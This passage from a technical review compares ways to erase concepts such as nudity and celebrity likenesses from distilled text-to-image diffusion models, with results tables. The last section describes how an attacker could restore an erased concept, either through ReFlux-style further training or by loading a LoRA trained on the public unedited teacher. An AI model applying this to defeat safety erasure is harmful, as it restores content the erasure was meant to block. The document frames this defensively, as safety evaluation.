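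Loading the LoRA also worked better than distilling the erased teacher, although both students contain the same erasure E and differ only in whether it was present during distillation. Distilling from the erased teacher seems to have undone some of the erasure, as expected from the argument about the loss minimum. The evidence is thin because it comes from one erasure method, one concept and, for this comparison, one model. The comparison also covers only unsafe rates, so the routes could rank differently on damage to image quality.

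Gandikota and Bau provide the strongest evidence that LoRAs trained on a base model still work on its distilled versions, though they did not test erasure. They trained LoRAs to add an attribute or a style to SDXL's images, then loaded them without further training onto four distilled versions, including SDXL-Lightning, which combines step-by-step distillation with a discriminator. The table gives the percentage change in CLIP score that each LoRA produced, with the average over the six LoRAs in the last column.

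| Model | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour | Crayon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 | 26.8 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 29.8 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 | 28.9 |

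On average, the LoRAs kept between 87% and 103% of their effect. Individual results varied more. The smile LoRA was 70% stronger on SDXL Turbo than on SDXL, but 29% weaker on Lightning.

Such variation matters little when a LoRA adjusts a smile, because the user can turn the LoRA's strength up or down. It matters more for erasure, where safety depends on how often the LoRA fails. An erasure LoRA could shift the student's average image almost as far as it shifted the teacher's and still leave nudity in many more images. This may be why the erasure LoRAs lost some of their effect while the LoRAs for attributes and styles mostly kept theirs. A developer could try to compensate by multiplying the erasure LoRA by a factor slightly above one.

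Moving a LoRA requires access to the teacher and a student with layers of the same shape. Once the LoRA is trained, moving it takes almost no compute, and the same LoRA can be used on every such student of that teacher. But the training method matters more than whether the LoRA is trained on the teacher or the student. DICE, which trains on the student, gave both students lower NudeNet rates than even the teachers erased with EraseAnything. ESD also removed more nudity from both teachers than EraseAnything did, so an ESD LoRA trained on the teacher would be a better candidate for moving.

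### Erasing during distillation

A developer can also leave the teacher unedited and erase the concept while training the student. *Score Forgetting Distillation* does this for one-step students. Besides the student and the frozen teacher, it uses a helper network that learns to denoise images the student generates.

Let c be the concept to erase, a a harmless replacement and p any other prompt. Write ε for the teacher's noise prediction and ε_h for the helper's. Apart from a weight for each noise level, the student's loss is

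λ·‖ε(z_p, p) − ε_h(z_p, p)‖² + μ·‖ε(z_c, a) − ε_h(z_c, c)‖²

Here z_p and z_c are the student's images for p and c, mixed with fresh noise. The first term is ordinary distillation, and it reaches zero when the student's images for p have the same distribution as the teacher's. The second term reaches zero when the student's images for c have the same distribution as the teacher's images for a. The constants λ and μ set the balance between preserving and forgetting.

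Minimising this loss directly works poorly, because the helper's prediction depends on the student and the program ignores that dependence when it calculates gradients. The developers therefore rewrite the loss. Let x be the student's image, A the teacher's estimate of x from the noisy version, and B the helper's estimate. They train on

(A − B)·(A − x) − α·‖A − B‖²

with α set to 1 or 1.2. An ideal helper returns the average of all images x that could have produced the noisy latent, so (A − B)·(A − x) and ‖A − B‖² have the same average. Their gradients differ, however, once the program treats B as fixed. Earlier work on distillation had found that the first expression trains a student well by itself and the second doesn't. Subtracting the second is a heuristic meant to cancel some of the bias.

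On CIFAR-10, the developers erased airplanes by replacing them with cars. They used a classifier to measure how often requests for airplanes produced images without one, and computed FID on the other nine classes.

| Method | No longer an airplane | FID | Network passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without airplanes | 98.5% | 7.94 | 1,000 |
| ESD | 91.2% | 12.68 | 2,000 |
| SalUn | 99.96% | 11.25 | 2,000 |
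| Score Forgetting Distillation | 99.6% | 5.35 | 1 |

SalUn, which updates only the weights most relevant to forgetting, removed slightly more airplanes but produced worse images and needed real training data.

The developers also tried distilling first and forgetting afterwards. Forgetting in the finished student took only about 1,500 steps to reach 99.5%, with an FID of 5.73, and further training made the images worse. Doing both at once gave slightly better final results, but separate stages suit anyone who receives new removal requests after distillation.

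The Stable Diffusion results cover only the two-stage version, so they show how well a developer can edit a finished student with the help of its unedited teacher, and they don't test erasure during distillation. A face detector recognised Brad Pitt in 2.5% of the student's images, compared with 60.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Angelina Jolie in 1.1%, compared with 73.8%. Only about 2% of the student's images had no face, compared with about a third after ESD-x. On the I2P prompts, 11.0% of images were inappropriate, compared with 26.9% for a student distilled without forgetting, but the CLIP score fell from 31.2 to 30.3.

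### Forgetting from examples

*Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (Leonov, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to erase content for which the developer has example pictures but no prompt or class label. Inverse distillation trains the student to generate the data that the finished teacher fits best, which should be the data the teacher learned from. This reverses ordinary training, which finds the model that best fits a set of data.

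To make the student forget a concept, the training program mixes real examples of that concept with the student's images. Suppose the teacher learned from ten kinds of digit in equal numbers, and the developer wants to remove zeros. The program builds a mixture of 10% real zeros and 90% student images. This mixture matches the teacher's training data only if the student draws the other nine digits and no zeros. If 5% of the student's images were zeros, the mixture would contain 14.5% zeros instead of 10%.

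Let L(f, D) be the usual training loss of a model f on data D, and let M be the mixture, with a share ρ of examples to be forgotten. The student minimises

L(teacher, M) − min over f of L(f, M)

The second term is the lowest loss that any model could reach on the mixture, so the difference is never negative. It is zero when M has the same distribution as the teacher's training data. In practice, a second network trains on the mixture to approximate the best model, and its updates alternate with the student's. The same formula works for noise and velocity predictions.

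Leonov and colleagues prove that the ideal student produces only the remaining data if ρ equals the true share of the unwanted content, written π. If ρ is smaller than π, the ideal student still produces that content in a share

(π − ρ)/(1 − ρ)

of its images. With π = 0.10 and ρ = 0.05, about 5.3% of the images would still be zeros. Leonov and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ, since it also controls the balance between forgetting and image quality.

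In their tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, the models produced far fewer images from the forgotten classes and preserved the quality of the others. These models took no text prompts. The developer of a text-to-image model would rarely know what share of the training data shows nudity or imitates a given artist. If that share were tiny, the examples would also have almost no weight in the mixture, so the signal to forget them might be very weak.

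Neither method edits the teacher, and both can start the student from the teacher's weights. A student that starts this way can already generate the unwanted concept, so its training has to overcome that ability. A low rate of unwanted images doesn't prove that the ability is gone.

### Further training after release

Anyone with a student's weights can continue training it. The ReFlux attack does this with a LoRA trained to restore an erased concept. It had usually succeeded against EraseAnything on FLUX dev, but Ziv and Sharif found that it barely raised the unsafe rates of few-step models. They suspect that it fails for the same reasons as EraseAnything, since it trains in a similar way but towards the opposite goal. Their paper gives no figures for this test, as its reviewers pointed out.

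An attacker may not need to train on the student. Gandikota and Bau also moved LoRAs from SDXL to its distilled versions. These LoRAs were made with DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, two methods that teach a model a particular subject or style from a few pictures. If such LoRAs work as well on an erased student as on an unedited one, an attacker could train a LoRA of the erased person or style on a public teacher and load it onto the student. This would be a threat to a developer who publishes only an erased student when the unedited teacher is already available. A realistic test of an erased student should therefore include LoRAs trained on its teacher.
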